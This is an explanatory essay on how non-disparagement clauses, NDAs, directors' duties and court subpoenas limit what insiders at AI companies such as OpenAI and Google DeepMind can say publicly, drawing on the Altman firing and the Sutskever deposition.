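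The company made a more formal commitment in October 2024, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules. It said that any non-disparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause existed. The freedom to reveal the clause matters because outsiders who know about it can take it into account. But both promises are about safety, so a former employee who thinks that Anthropic treats its staff badly or overcharges its customers might still have signed away the right to say so.

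### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, make the promise when they are hired. According to Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, their employment contract bars them for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. Kokotajlo could refuse to sign when he left, but DeepMind researchers have already agreed by the time they leave.

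Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on running electricity grids more efficiently. She resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's military work. She objected to its classified agreement with the Pentagon and to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli state. Google has said that its work for Israel isn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks.

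Liguori had first tried to object inside the company. *Public still unaware of Google's complicity* (Ette Media, 2026) reports that executives did not satisfy her. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) adds that a senior manager refused to let her raise Nimbus at a team meeting. Liguori says that when she posted news articles about Nimbus on internal channels, the company deleted those that contained the word "genocide", saying its policies forbid aggressive language.

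Much of what she has said since then is speech that only a non-disparagement clause would restrict. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society "will definitely be a net evil". That is an opinion and reveals no secret. She also told Ette Media that people inside Google and an outside consultancy had warned the company that Nimbus could contribute to human rights violations. The New York Times had reported such warnings in 2024, so Google would have little basis for complaint under her NDA. A lifelong ban on negative statements would clearly cover both remarks.

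In a contract, "disparagement" means whatever the contract defines it to mean, and the clause covers negative opinions in general if Steinhorn describes it correctly. Liguori says that "criticism is not disparagement", and many people would agree with her about the ordinary meaning of the words.

Liguori also published the terms of the contract, and colleagues checked their own contracts. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that she was one of two DeepMind researchers who resigned in October over military work, and that their departures prompted the checks. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on a Washington Post article of 3 November, reports that dozens of employees joined a discussion group about the clause and that some of them compared the clause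 to George Orwell's *1984*. Staff also petitioned their managers to remove the clause.

Google responded in the first week of November, when an executive told the British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, the company had begun removing the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones.

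A researcher who joins next month will be free to criticise Google once she leaves, while one who joined in 2023 has to rely on what an executive told a staff meeting. That promise has some value, because English courts will sometimes hold a company to a promise not to use its contractual rights if the other person relied on it and going back on it would be unfair. But a judge may let the company change its mind after giving reasonable notice, and a former employee would have to argue all this in court. OpenAI's release was firmer because the company wrote to former employees individually and gave up the clause. Google's promise also covers only people who have left. Someone who still works at DeepMind and criticises it in public has no assurance, except for disclosures that UK whistleblowing law protects regardless of the contract.

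Some press coverage calls the clause an NDA, which makes Google's concession sound bigger than it is, because staff who leave DeepMind must still keep its secrets. An anonymous employee told the Post that people often learn about actual and potential harms from AI only when insiders speak out. Google hasn't given anyone permission to describe harms that appear only in internal documents.

Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that the company was also looking to amend the old contracts retroactively. No one else has reported this, her newsletter is sympathetic to the employees, and Google has not confirmed it. She also describes a coming vote on whether a union should represent DeepMind's 1,200 London employees, and says managers have become wary of pushing too hard against it. That would give Google a reason to settle the matter soon. Liguori told her that no other leading AI company has a clause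 this restrictive. This fits what OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2024, but the claim is hard to check because most employment contracts are private.

### What US law allows

Nobody has tested the OpenAI or the DeepMind clause in court. American rules on such clauses protect some kinds of speech and some kinds of worker, but leave large gaps.

California's rules are more generous. Since 2022, employers there may not require an employee to sign a non-disparagement clause as a condition of her job, or in return for a raise or bonus, if it would stop her from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. These include harassment, discrimination and anything else she has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. A separation agreement with a non-disparagement clause must state this exception. The employer must also tell her that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do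 so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have included exactly five business days.

The statute's protection depends on whether the conduct is "unlawful". If Ruth saw her manager falsify a report to a regulator, no clause could stop her from saying so. If she merely thinks the product isn't safe enough for children, she may be criticising something legal, and a Californian company can still pay her never to say it. The rules are also looser when she is settling a claim she has already filed, which is when a company most wants to buy silence. They protect employees, so a board member who was never on the payroll can't rely on them. Someone who works in London usually can't either.

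Federal labour law also restricts promises not to criticise an employer. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that applies the Act, ruled on severance agreements that McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, had offered to 11 employees it had permanently laid off. The agreements contained broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The Board decided that the hospital broke the law by offering them, even to people who never signed, because the terms would discourage employees from using their rights. The ruling overturned two decisions from 2020 that had been more favourable to employers.

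The ruling has seemed less secure since then. In September 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the result against the hospital but took no position on whether the Board had been right to abandon the 2020 approach. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel, its chief prosecutor, withdrew a memo in which his predecessor had interpreted the decision very broadly. The withdrawal didn't overturn the ruling, but it signalled to employers that prosecutors had become less interested in such cases. Republican appointees have held a majority on the Board since December 2025, and the Board could return to the older rule.

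Even at its strongest, the decision would leave out many of the insiders the public most wants to hear from. The Act doesn't cover supervisors, managers or independent contractors, so executives are certainly excluded. If Ruth has authority to assign work to two junior testers and uses her own judgment in doing so, she may well count as a supervisor.

Legal protection also depends on what the employee says. In 1953 the Supreme Court considered the case of technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, who handed out leaflets during a contract dispute. The leaflets attacked the station's programmes as second-rate and didn't mention the dispute. The Court let the station dismiss the technicians because they had attacked the product without connecting it to their working conditions. An AI researcher who says only that the chatbot is dangerous sounds rather like the technicians,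 whereas one who says that her team has to skip tests because managers set impossible deadlines is talking partly about her working conditions.

An employee could also challenge OpenAI's agreement under ordinary contract law. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering units that the employee had already earned. Someone told she must one day sign a release of claims would hardly expect it to include a lifelong ban on criticism. OpenAI could have replied that the equity documents had required a release from the start, so nobody had ever owned the units without that condition. I think the employee has the stronger argument, at least about the ban on criticism, but few people would want to risk most of their savings on it with seven days to decide.

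### Whether an unenforced clause still keeps people quiet

One DeepMind employee told the Post that if the clause isn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Such a clause keeps people quiet only if they know about it, fear what might happen if they ignore it, and would otherwise criticise the company.

Employees often don't know whether they have promised not to criticise their company. DeepMind staff reportedly checked their contracts only after Liguori's resignation, so for some of them the clause can't have had much effect before then. A few may even have become more cautious because the protest reminded them of a promise they had forgotten. People leaving OpenAI knew what they were signing, because the company had made their savings depend on it.

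People can fear a lawsuit even when it is unlikely. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 2% chance that her old company will sue over a remark, and that defending herself would cost $200,000. The expected cost of the remark is $4,000, and it earns her nothing. She may also worry more about the small chance of ruin than about the average. Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that a lawsuit from a company worth about $3.5 trillion was a different kind of risk. A promise not to enforce the clause reduces this fear, and a written release would reduce it further.

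The best evidence comes from non-compete clauses, which are promises not to join a rival. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, a 2020 paper by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, used a survey of about 11,500 American workers. Workers with such a clause were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states where courts won't enforce it. Their beliefs about the risk of a lawsuit seemed to matter more than the law did. The study shows a correlation, and changing jobs isn't the same as criticising an employer. Still, a worker who turns down a better salary because of an unenforceable promise gives up more than Ruth would by staying off a podcast.

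The hardest thing to show is that people would have spoken out without these promises. Hilton said that he had no intention of criticising OpenAI when he signed the agreement. Yet within two weeks of his release he signed the 2024 open letter calling for AI employees to have a right to warn the public. Most of the others whom OpenAI released have published no serious criticism of it. They may have none, their NDAs may cover the interesting part of what they know, or they may not want to upset old friends.

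Liguori broke the clause openly, and Google backed down within about two weeks. She told Ette Media that the boundaries employees perceive differ from the real ones, and in her case they did. But she had already decided to leave, considered her cause worth a lawsuit, and couldn't know beforehand how Google would react. An employee who only thinks that a launch was somewhat rushed has much less reason to find out where the real boundary is.

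## What board members owe the company after a dispute

A board member who never signed an NDA or a non-disparagement clause may still be less free to discuss the company than an employee. Directors owe duties because of their position, whatever they signed, while an employee's duties come mostly from contracts.

### How a director differs from an employee

Unlike Ruth, whose manager can dismiss her, directors supervise the managers and decide who runs the company. They can ask for almost any document, and the company's lawyers advise them directly. But they act as a group, and a single director can't speak for the company unless the board authorises it.

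Suppose Tom sits on the board of Ruth's company and sees her unpublished test figure in a board paper. If he thinks customers should know, he can ask the chief executive to publish it, put the question to a vote and, with enough support, replace a chief executive who refuses. Ruth can do none of this, so Tom has a weaker excuse than she does for going to a reporter while he is on the board. If he loses the vote, the figure stays confidential. If he then leaves after a quarrel, he still knows the figure but no longer has a say in its release.

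### Loyalty and confidentiality in Delaware

Many large American companies are Delaware corporations, and so is OpenAI's nonprofit. Directors of Delaware corporations owe a fiduciary duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a fiduciary duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. According to a guide to board confidentiality on JD Supra, lawyers generally accept that loyalty includes keeping the company's secrets, but the exact scope of that obligation is unsettled.

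*Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* (Noble, 2012) is one of the few rulings on a dissenting director who leaked confidential information. Simon Michael, an investor on the board of a small company, thought that the chief executive wanted too much pay and had too much power over the other directors. When the company was short of cash, Michael gave confidential information to the only investor still likely to put money in and tried to talk that investor out of it. He hoped that a desperate board would give his side another seat. Michael said he wanted better governance, while the company said he wanted power, and the judge thought the truth lay somewhere in between. The judge still found that Michael had breached his duty of loyalty, because a director can be disloyal even if he honestly believes he is helping the company.

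The breach cost Michael very little. The company got the $3 million he had tried to block, so it couldn't show a loss, and Noble refused to make him pay its legal fees. One of Noble's reasons, according to the legal blog Delaware Litigation (2012), was that a majority could use such awards as a "hammer" to silence directors who disagree with it. The court, unusually, vacated the decision in 2015, so the ruling shows how one Delaware judge reasoned but isn't binding. It would also be a poor guide for a director who exposes misconduct, because Michael's information wasn't about any wrongdoing, according to Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains A Director's Duty Of Loyalty*.

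The same court dealt with another leak in January 2024. Andrew Teno, a director of the life sciences company Illumina, worked for a business affiliated with the investor Carl Icahn. Teno passed confidential board material, including legal advice, to Icahn's companies, which used it to draft a lawsuit over how Illumina was run. Hughes Hubbard's *If You Have Someone Else’s Stuff, You’ve Gotta Give It Back* (2024) reports that the judge struck the material from the complaint, noting that Teno had agreed to a code of conduct that forbade such sharing. The judge also acknowledged that Delaware has no "bright-line rule" about what directors may do with company information, and didn't decide whether Teno was liable.

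Both men were still directors when they shared the information. A director who leaves no longer owes the company most of her duties, so she may, for example, work for a rival. But Delaware judges have held that people who leave such positions may not exploit confidential information they got there. Those cases are mostly about people using the information to make money. The law is much less clear about a former director who tells a journalist how the chief executive treated the board. She takes no business from the company, but she reveals things she learned in confidence. She may also have signed a code of conduct or a settlement that still applies.

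Companies usually agree to pay their directors' legal costs in lawsuits over what they did on the board. That agreement might well not cover a lawsuit over an interview a former director gave six months after leaving, and few would want to test this in court.

### Who controls the company's legal advice

The rule about legal advice is clearer. Attorney-client privilege is the right to keep legal advice secret, and when the advice is given to a company, the right belongs to the company. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985). A federal regulator was investigating a bankrupt commodities brokerage in Chicago, and the firm's former lawyer refused to answer 23 questions, citing the firm's privilege. The bankruptcy trustee waived (gave up) the privilege. Two brothers who had been directors of the firm objected, but the Court sided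 with the trustee.

The justices also said that when new managers take over a company that isn't bankrupt, they gain control of its privilege and can waive it even for advice their predecessors received. Both sides agreed on this, so the Court didn't have to decide it. One of the brothers had resigned as a director shortly before the court-appointed receiver took charge, and the Court said in a footnote that he kept no control over the privilege.

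Suppose the company's lawyer told Tom's board that leaving Ruth's figure out of the safety report could mislead customers. After Tom leaves, he can't waive the privilege over that advice, so he can't publish it or allow the lawyer to. His successors can, even if it embarrasses him. The privilege covers what the directors and the lawyer said to each other, but not the underlying facts, so mentioning the figure to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. The figure is still confidential, though, so Tom may not feel much freer to reveal it. If he hired his own lawyer, he can disclose that lawyer's advice.

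### What changes on a nonprofit board

OpenAI's directors ran a nonprofit that controlled a business. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe loyalty to the organisation and its charitable purpose. They may therefore make decisions that would look strange at an ordinary company, such as giving up a large profit to avoid a danger to the public. The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* describes the board as having a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success. OpenAI's 2018 charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

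Members of the public can't enforce that sentence. State attorneys general supervise charities, and those of Delaware and California supervised OpenAI. Shareholders of an ordinary company can vote directors out, sue them and insist on honest information before a vote. Nobody had equivalent rights over OpenAI's board. The mission gave directors more freedom to decide what was good for the organisation, but it didn't entitle any one of them to publish the organisation's secrets.

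### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. The remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) announced that a "deliberative review" by the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board gave no example of what he had said or hidden, and did not explain why.

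The directors' legal power to explain the firing was greatest that weekend, when they controlled the company's confidential information and its legal privilege. A majority could have decided that a fuller account would serve the nonprofit. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned, and by 21 November the board had agreed to take him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. These three now decided what OpenAI would reveal about the firing, including any advice its lawyers had given the old board.

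#### The lawyer's warning

Toner described some of what had happened that week in an interview with the Wall Street Journal on 7 December, which Robison summarised in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (2023). She said an OpenAI lawyer had told her that the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she didn't resign immediately. She called this an "intimidation tactic".

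The warning oversimplified the law. Courts don't usually hold directors liable for honest, informed decisions that turn out badly, and a nonprofit's directors don't have to sacrifice its purpose to save a business. Toner replied that even OpenAI's destruction might "align with the mission". The lawyer could have made a better argument about the duty of care, since the board had acted in a hurry. Still, Toner was hearing that she might be personally to blame for the collapse of a company worth tens of billions of dollars.

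The lawyer was pressing her to resign, not to keep quiet, so the episode doesn't prove that OpenAI used a legal threat to stop her from talking to journalists. She was also willing to describe the conversation within weeks. If the lawyer was arguing the executives' side rather than advising the board, the conversation probably wasn't privileged.

#### Toner's interview in December 2023

In the same interview, Toner said the board had fired Altman because it couldn't trust him, not because of AI safety. She declined to discuss the specific incidents, and Robison doesn't report why. Toner may still have had duties of confidentiality, wanted to protect employees who had confided in the board, or worried about being sued for defamation. The day after the interview, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing, so she may also have wanted to leave the details to an investigation.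 These are guesses, and more than one may be right.

#### The WilmerHale summary in March 2024

The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board. The lawyers attributed his firing to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told its investors, partners and customers. They found that the old board had acted without a full inquiry and hadn't given Altman a chance to respond. They concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

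The finding about discretion supports Toner against the lawyer's warning. It is fairly good evidence because the directors who commissioned the review had decided to keep Altman and had no obvious reason to favor the people who fired him. Taylor also told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

OpenAI didn't publish the report itself, and Fortune (2024) noted that the summary didn't explain what had caused the loss of trust. The company didn't say in its announcement why it withheld the full report. It may have wanted to protect its legal privilege, since publishing a law firm's full report can make it harder to keep the underlying interviews out of later lawsuits. It may also have wanted to spare its chief executive.

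According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" the old board's decision and reasons. That means the directors honestly gave their reason for firing Altman, but it doesn't settle whether he had in fact been candid with them. OpenAI's list of things that didn't cause the firing also leaves out what Altman told the board, which was the directors' whole complaint.

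#### Toner's and McCauley's accounts in May 2024

On 26 May 2024, eleven weeks after the review closed, Toner and McCauley published an article in The Economist. They wrote that senior leaders at OpenAI had brought the board "grave concerns" about Altman, including that he cultivated a "toxic culture of lying" (Crowley, 2024, *OpenAI crisis*). Musk's lawyer later put that phrase to Altman as McCauley's accusation, but she and Toner were reporting what others had told them.

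Toner gave examples on a podcast a few days later. She said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2024), she said he lied to other directors to get her off the board after she published a research paper that annoyed him. She also said that two executives had come to the board with screenshots in October 2023 and said they couldn't trust Altman, but she didn't name them or release the screenshots.

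Toner said the directors had told almost nobody except their lawyers about their plans because they thought Altman would do everything he could to stop them if he found out. That explains why they didn't prepare the staff or Microsoft for the news, but not why they gave no examples on 18 November, when Altman already knew. She also said that she couldn't share every example, and a listener can't tell whether a legal duty, a promise to an executive or her own discretion prevented her.

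Her reasons for speaking in May are only partly on record. The Economist article argued that AI companies can't govern themselves and need regulation, with OpenAI as its main evidence. She may also have been waiting for the review to end, or have felt safer once the row over exit agreements had made criticism of Altman more common.

Toner's examples fit the WilmerHale summary better than the press coverage suggested. A director can fire a chief executive for giving her wrong information about safety checks without believing that any product is dangerous, because her complaint is about his honesty. The examples also differ in seriousness. In the ones about ChatGPT and the startup fund, Altman failed to tell the board something, and in the other two he said something untrue, if Toner is right.

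Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist on 30 May, as Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported. They rejected the two women's claims, cited WilmerHale's finding about safety and regretted that Toner "continues to revisit issues" that the review had examined. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. But a chief executive who has just survived a firing has good reason to be open with his new directors, so outsiders can infer little from this about how he treated the old ones. Taylor and Summers also pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This makes the launch look more routine, but it doesn't contradict Toner's account, which she repeated to a jury in 2026, according to Daily Journal's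 *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

Taylor and Summers presented Toner's remarks as unhelpful, not as a breach of duty. Suing her would have made it harder to move on from the dispute, and it would have let her lawyers demand the documents that OpenAI had just declined to publish.

### Toner's paper of October 2023

The paper that annoyed Altman raises a different problem, because Toner was still a director when she published it. She wrote it with colleagues at CSET, the Georgetown research centre where she worked. It is about "costly signals", which are statements or actions that will hurt the sender if he doesn't keep his word. For example, a government that publicly promises to test its military AI will look bad if it doesn't. One of the paper's three case studies, on companies that release large language models, praised Anthropic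 for holding back Claude until another company had released something similar, and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's launch seemed to have set off elsewhere.

None of this appears to have come from the boardroom, and the launch of ChatGPT was public, so the paper raises a question of loyalty rather than confidentiality. Delaware judges have written that a director must "absolutely" refrain from harming the corporation. Taken literally, that would forbid almost any public criticism by a director. But OpenAI's purpose was to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone, and a paper on how companies can show restraint arguably served that purpose. Toner also wrote it as part of her job as a researcher, and the board that appointed her presumably knew that she published research. A court would probably have found no breach.

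It could still have been a bad idea. Readers give a director's criticism extra weight because they assume she knows more than she is saying, and this director was also praising a direct competitor. She could have raised the matter with Altman privately. Sutskever, who voted to fire Altman about a month after the paper came out, testified in 2025 that he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He had at one point supported removing her from the board. His opinion carries some weight because he wasn't simply taking Altman's side, but by the time he testified, he remembered only that the paper praised Anthropic, not what the criticism was.

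If Altman misled other directors about the paper, he had no right to, even if the paper was a mistake. Toner said on the podcast that the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him at that point. By her account, the paper added to existing distrust.

### Did the board owe the public an explanation?

Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who later testified for the company, argued in 2024 that firing Altman was the wrong decision but not an unreasonable one. He thought that even if the decision had been right, the directors owed a clear and convincing explanation to everyone with a stake in OpenAI, not just its employees.

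The claim that OpenAI's directors owed the public an explanation for firing the chief executive is weak legally but much stronger morally. Even a listed American company, which has to announce that its chief executive has left, doesn't have to explain why it fired him. A charity's directors answer to the state attorney general, not to the public. But OpenAI had told the public that its directors would protect humanity's interests and that the independent ones held no equity. Without shareholders to question the board, outsiders could judge whether OpenAI was keeping that promise only by what the directors chose to tell them.

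The best reason for the board to hold something back is to protect the executives who complained to it privately about Altman. They would have had to keep working for him if he returned, as he did. Leaving out their names might not have protected them, because Altman could often have worked out who had been in a meeting or who had a particular screenshot. That is a good reason to withhold the screenshots, but the board could have mentioned ChatGPT and the startup fund without exposing any employee.

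Directors also need to be candid with one another. A director is unlikely to admit in a meeting that they don't understand a safety report if they expect to read about it in a newspaper, and a chief executive who expects leaks will tell the board less. This is a reason not to publish what directors said in their discussions, but it is a poor reason to hide that a chief executive kept things from them, since the directors thought the chief executive had not been candid with the board.

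Legal risk is a more serious worry for a former director than for a sitting board. The four directors could have approved a statement together, with a lawyer checking each sentence. In December, Toner had no authority to release anything, and anyone who sued would have sued her personally. If the directors owed the public an explanation, they should have given it before they left the board. All four are easier to blame for saying so little in November than Toner is for waiting until May.

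Perhaps the board members thought details would hurt OpenAI by frightening investors or making it impossible for Altman to leave on decent terms. But WilmerHale found that they hadn't expected the firing to destabilise the company, so they can't have weighed that danger very carefully. Saying little didn't prevent the harm either, because employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a board that wouldn't tell them what he had done.

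A fuller statement might not have changed their minds. Toner said on the podcast that Altman could give an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident, and that the directors lost trust because there were so many incidents. The examples the directors could most safely have published, ChatGPT and the startup fund, were also among the easiest to explain away.

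## When insiders are compelled to testify

Suppose the investors suing Ruth's company subpoena her. At her deposition, their lawyer asks how many of the 200 test runs went wrong. She has to answer "six", though her NDA would forbid her to tell a reporter the same thing.

### Why a promise of silence doesn't stop a subpoena

American courts don't let people avoid giving evidence by signing a contract. If they did, a company could prevent its employees from testifying by having them all sign NDAs. Most NDAs make an exception for disclosures the law requires, and many ask the employee to warn the company first so that its lawyers can object. A lawyer in the case can issue a subpoena without asking a judge, but a judge can fine or even jail a witness who ignores it.

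The questions must be relevant to the case. Musk sued over what had become of a charity, but in July 2025 magistrate judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's 2023 firing because they were relevant to Musk's claims, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). Lawyers could then question the former directors under oath about the details they had left out in public.

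A witness may still refuse some questions. Ruth doesn't have to reveal what she told her own lawyer, and she may not reveal the company's legal advice unless the company waives its privilege. She can also stay silent if her answer might help convict her of a crime. But she can't refuse just because the answer is a trade secret. A judge will usually make her answer and limit who may read it. For private matters such as her health or savings, a judge weighs her privacy against how much the case needs the answer.

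At a deposition, the lawyers usually state their objections for the record and the witness answers anyway. Under the federal rules, a lawyer may tell a witness not to answer for only three reasons: to protect a privilege, to enforce a limit the court has set, or to ask a judge to stop or restrict the questioning.

American subpoenas also have limited reach. A British researcher at Google DeepMind in London could ignore one, and the American lawyers would have to ask an English court for help. English courts tend to allow narrower questions than American courts do, and English lawsuits rarely involve depositions.

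### Ilya Sutskever's deposition

Ilya Sutskever had said very little in public about his part in firing Altman. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and started another company, Safe Superintelligence. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned him under oath in San Francisco on 1 October 2025, and then a lawyer for OpenAI did.

Sutskever testified that the independent directors had asked him for a memo on Altman before the firing. The 52-page memo was mostly screenshots with his comments, and on the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to those directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. He didn't show it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way" to make the discussions go away. When asked what he had wanted the board to do, he said "Termination." He had been considering it for at least a year, but too much of the board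 was friendly with Altman until several directors left.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then asked where the accusations came from. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had believed her and hadn't checked her account with the other people it described, because "it didn't occur to me". He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said the board's process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. In an interview, he could have described the memo without mentioning how little he had checked.

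Sutskever also described the weekend after the firing, when the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The press had reported an approach at the time. He said he had been on a call with Anthropic's leaders and was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all, and that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles Anthropic had raised.

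Molo asked several times what Sutskever's OpenAI equity was worth. His lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, let him say that he still had a stake and that its value had risen since he left, but told him not to give a figure. "I have to obey my attorney," he said. Near the end, Sutskever told Molo that nothing except her instructions prevented him from disclosing the details. Outsiders seldom get such a clear explanation of an insider's silence. Her instructions were open to challenge, because the federal rules don't let a lawyer block an answer on grounds of financial privacy.

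### The Brockman memo and the second session

During the deposition, Sutskever said he had written a similar memo criticising Greg Brockman and sent it to the board too. His lawyers had a copy. Molo complained that nobody had given it to him, and Agnolucci replied that Molo's side had never asked for it.

Hixson decided both disputes in Musk's favour on 17 October, ordering Sutskever to hand over the memo and sit for a second deposition about his stake. *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that the judge rejected Sutskever's argument that his finances were private. Musk's lawyers wanted to know the size of the stake because a witness has a reason to favour OpenAI if his shares would lose value when Musk won, and a jury might care whether Sutskever stood to lose thousands of dollars or billions. Hixson wrote that the public knew only that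 the memo was "self-deleting", so Musk's lawyers had no reason to think a copy existed, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025).

Sutskever offered to comply only in part, by letting the lawyers look at the memo under strict confidentiality and answering a narrow set of questions by video. Musk's side asked the court to begin contempt proceedings, which can end in fines. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit* reported that Sutskever called that request "hastily filed" and "manufactured". He also argued that Hixson's order violated his constitutional right to financial privacy. On 29 October (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Co-Founder Dodges Musk Contempt Bid, For Now*), Hixson refused to open contempt proceedings because his order had set no firm deadline. He then set a deadline of 5 November, which would apply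 unless the district court put his order on hold.

Two days later Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in charge of the case, upheld the order to produce the memo. She found that Hixson "did not act contrary to law" (MLex, 2025). A district judge can overturn a magistrate's ruling of this kind only if it was clearly wrong or unlawful, so the first decision usually stands. Public accounts do not make clear whether the second session ever took place.

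Sutskever faced no penalty for holding out, and he gained a few weeks. Holding out would be much harder for a witness with less money, because each round of the dispute adds to the legal bills.

### Who gets to see the answer

Giving the memo to Musk's lawyers didn't make it public. In a case like this, the two sides usually agree early on to a protective order, which the judge signs. Each side, and often each witness, can then mark documents and transcripts "confidential" or "highly confidential". The stricter label typically lets outside lawyers, experts and the court read the material, but not the opposing party. Musk owns xAI, a rival of OpenAI, so his lawyers might be allowed to read an OpenAI plan that he could not.

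Sutskever's side had labelled his deposition highly confidential from the start, according to Molo. Near the end, Molo asked a question that is missing from the published transcript. Lawyers for Microsoft and OpenAI immediately objected that the question violated the protective order, and Molo withdrew it.

A lawyer can apply these labels without asking a judge. Keeping the material secret is harder once someone files it in court, because the public has a right to read most of what judges rely on. In federal courts in the western states, a company that wants to seal evidence attached to a motion that could decide the case must give "compelling reasons". A trade secret can be one, but embarrassment alone isn't. In a discovery dispute, the company needs only "good cause", which is easier to show. A transcript page sealed during a discovery dispute can therefore become public if it is later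 filed with a motion that could decide the case.

Suppose the company's lawyers mark Ruth's whole deposition highly confidential. If the investors quote it to oppose summary judgment, the figure of 6 runs in 200 will probably become public, but her description of the account shared by all the logging servers will probably stay sealed. If the company settles the week before that filing, the lawyers will know both facts, but newspapers won't learn either. Once the figure is in a public court file, Ruth can repeat it without breaching an ordinary NDA, but she still can't mention the shared account.

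Much of Sutskever's transcript was public by early November 2025, probably because the lawyers needed it for their argument over the second session. In January 2026, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Brockman, Murati, Toner, McCauley and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) describes a text message in this evidence from OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, written in November 2023, when Microsoft was considering hiring most of OpenAI's staff. Lightcap wrote that paying for their equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares or $29 billion with them, which put Sutskever's stake at about $4 billion. Sutskever's lawyer had tried to keep that number out of his testimony, but the objection didn't cover other people's messages.

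Sutskever said at the trial in May 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion. The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation* put that at roughly 0.8% of OpenAI.

*Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued on 25 March by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, denied most of two requests to seal material and let Musk black out a single sentence. It did let Microsoft seal parts of an expert witness's testimony about an old family lawsuit unrelated to OpenAI. The court began releasing trial exhibits on 29 April, according to a running list in The Verge (2026). From 4 May anyone could listen to the trial live on YouTube (court notice, *Musk v. Altman trial*, 2026).

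Testimony can also end up in other lawsuits. Three days after the verdict, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions* (2026) reported that a magistrate judge had ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs in the copyright litigation the transcripts of Altman, Brockman, Nadella and a witness who had testified on OpenAI's behalf. Even if an insider answers Musk's lawyers carefully, a newspaper's lawyers may read the same answers for a different purpose.

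### Who pays the witness's lawyer

Molo also asked who was paying for Sutskever's lawyers. Agnolucci first told Sutskever not to answer, then withdrew her objection. Sutskever said he wasn't sure, but he had received no bills and thought OpenAI was probably paying, "because I don't know who else it would be".

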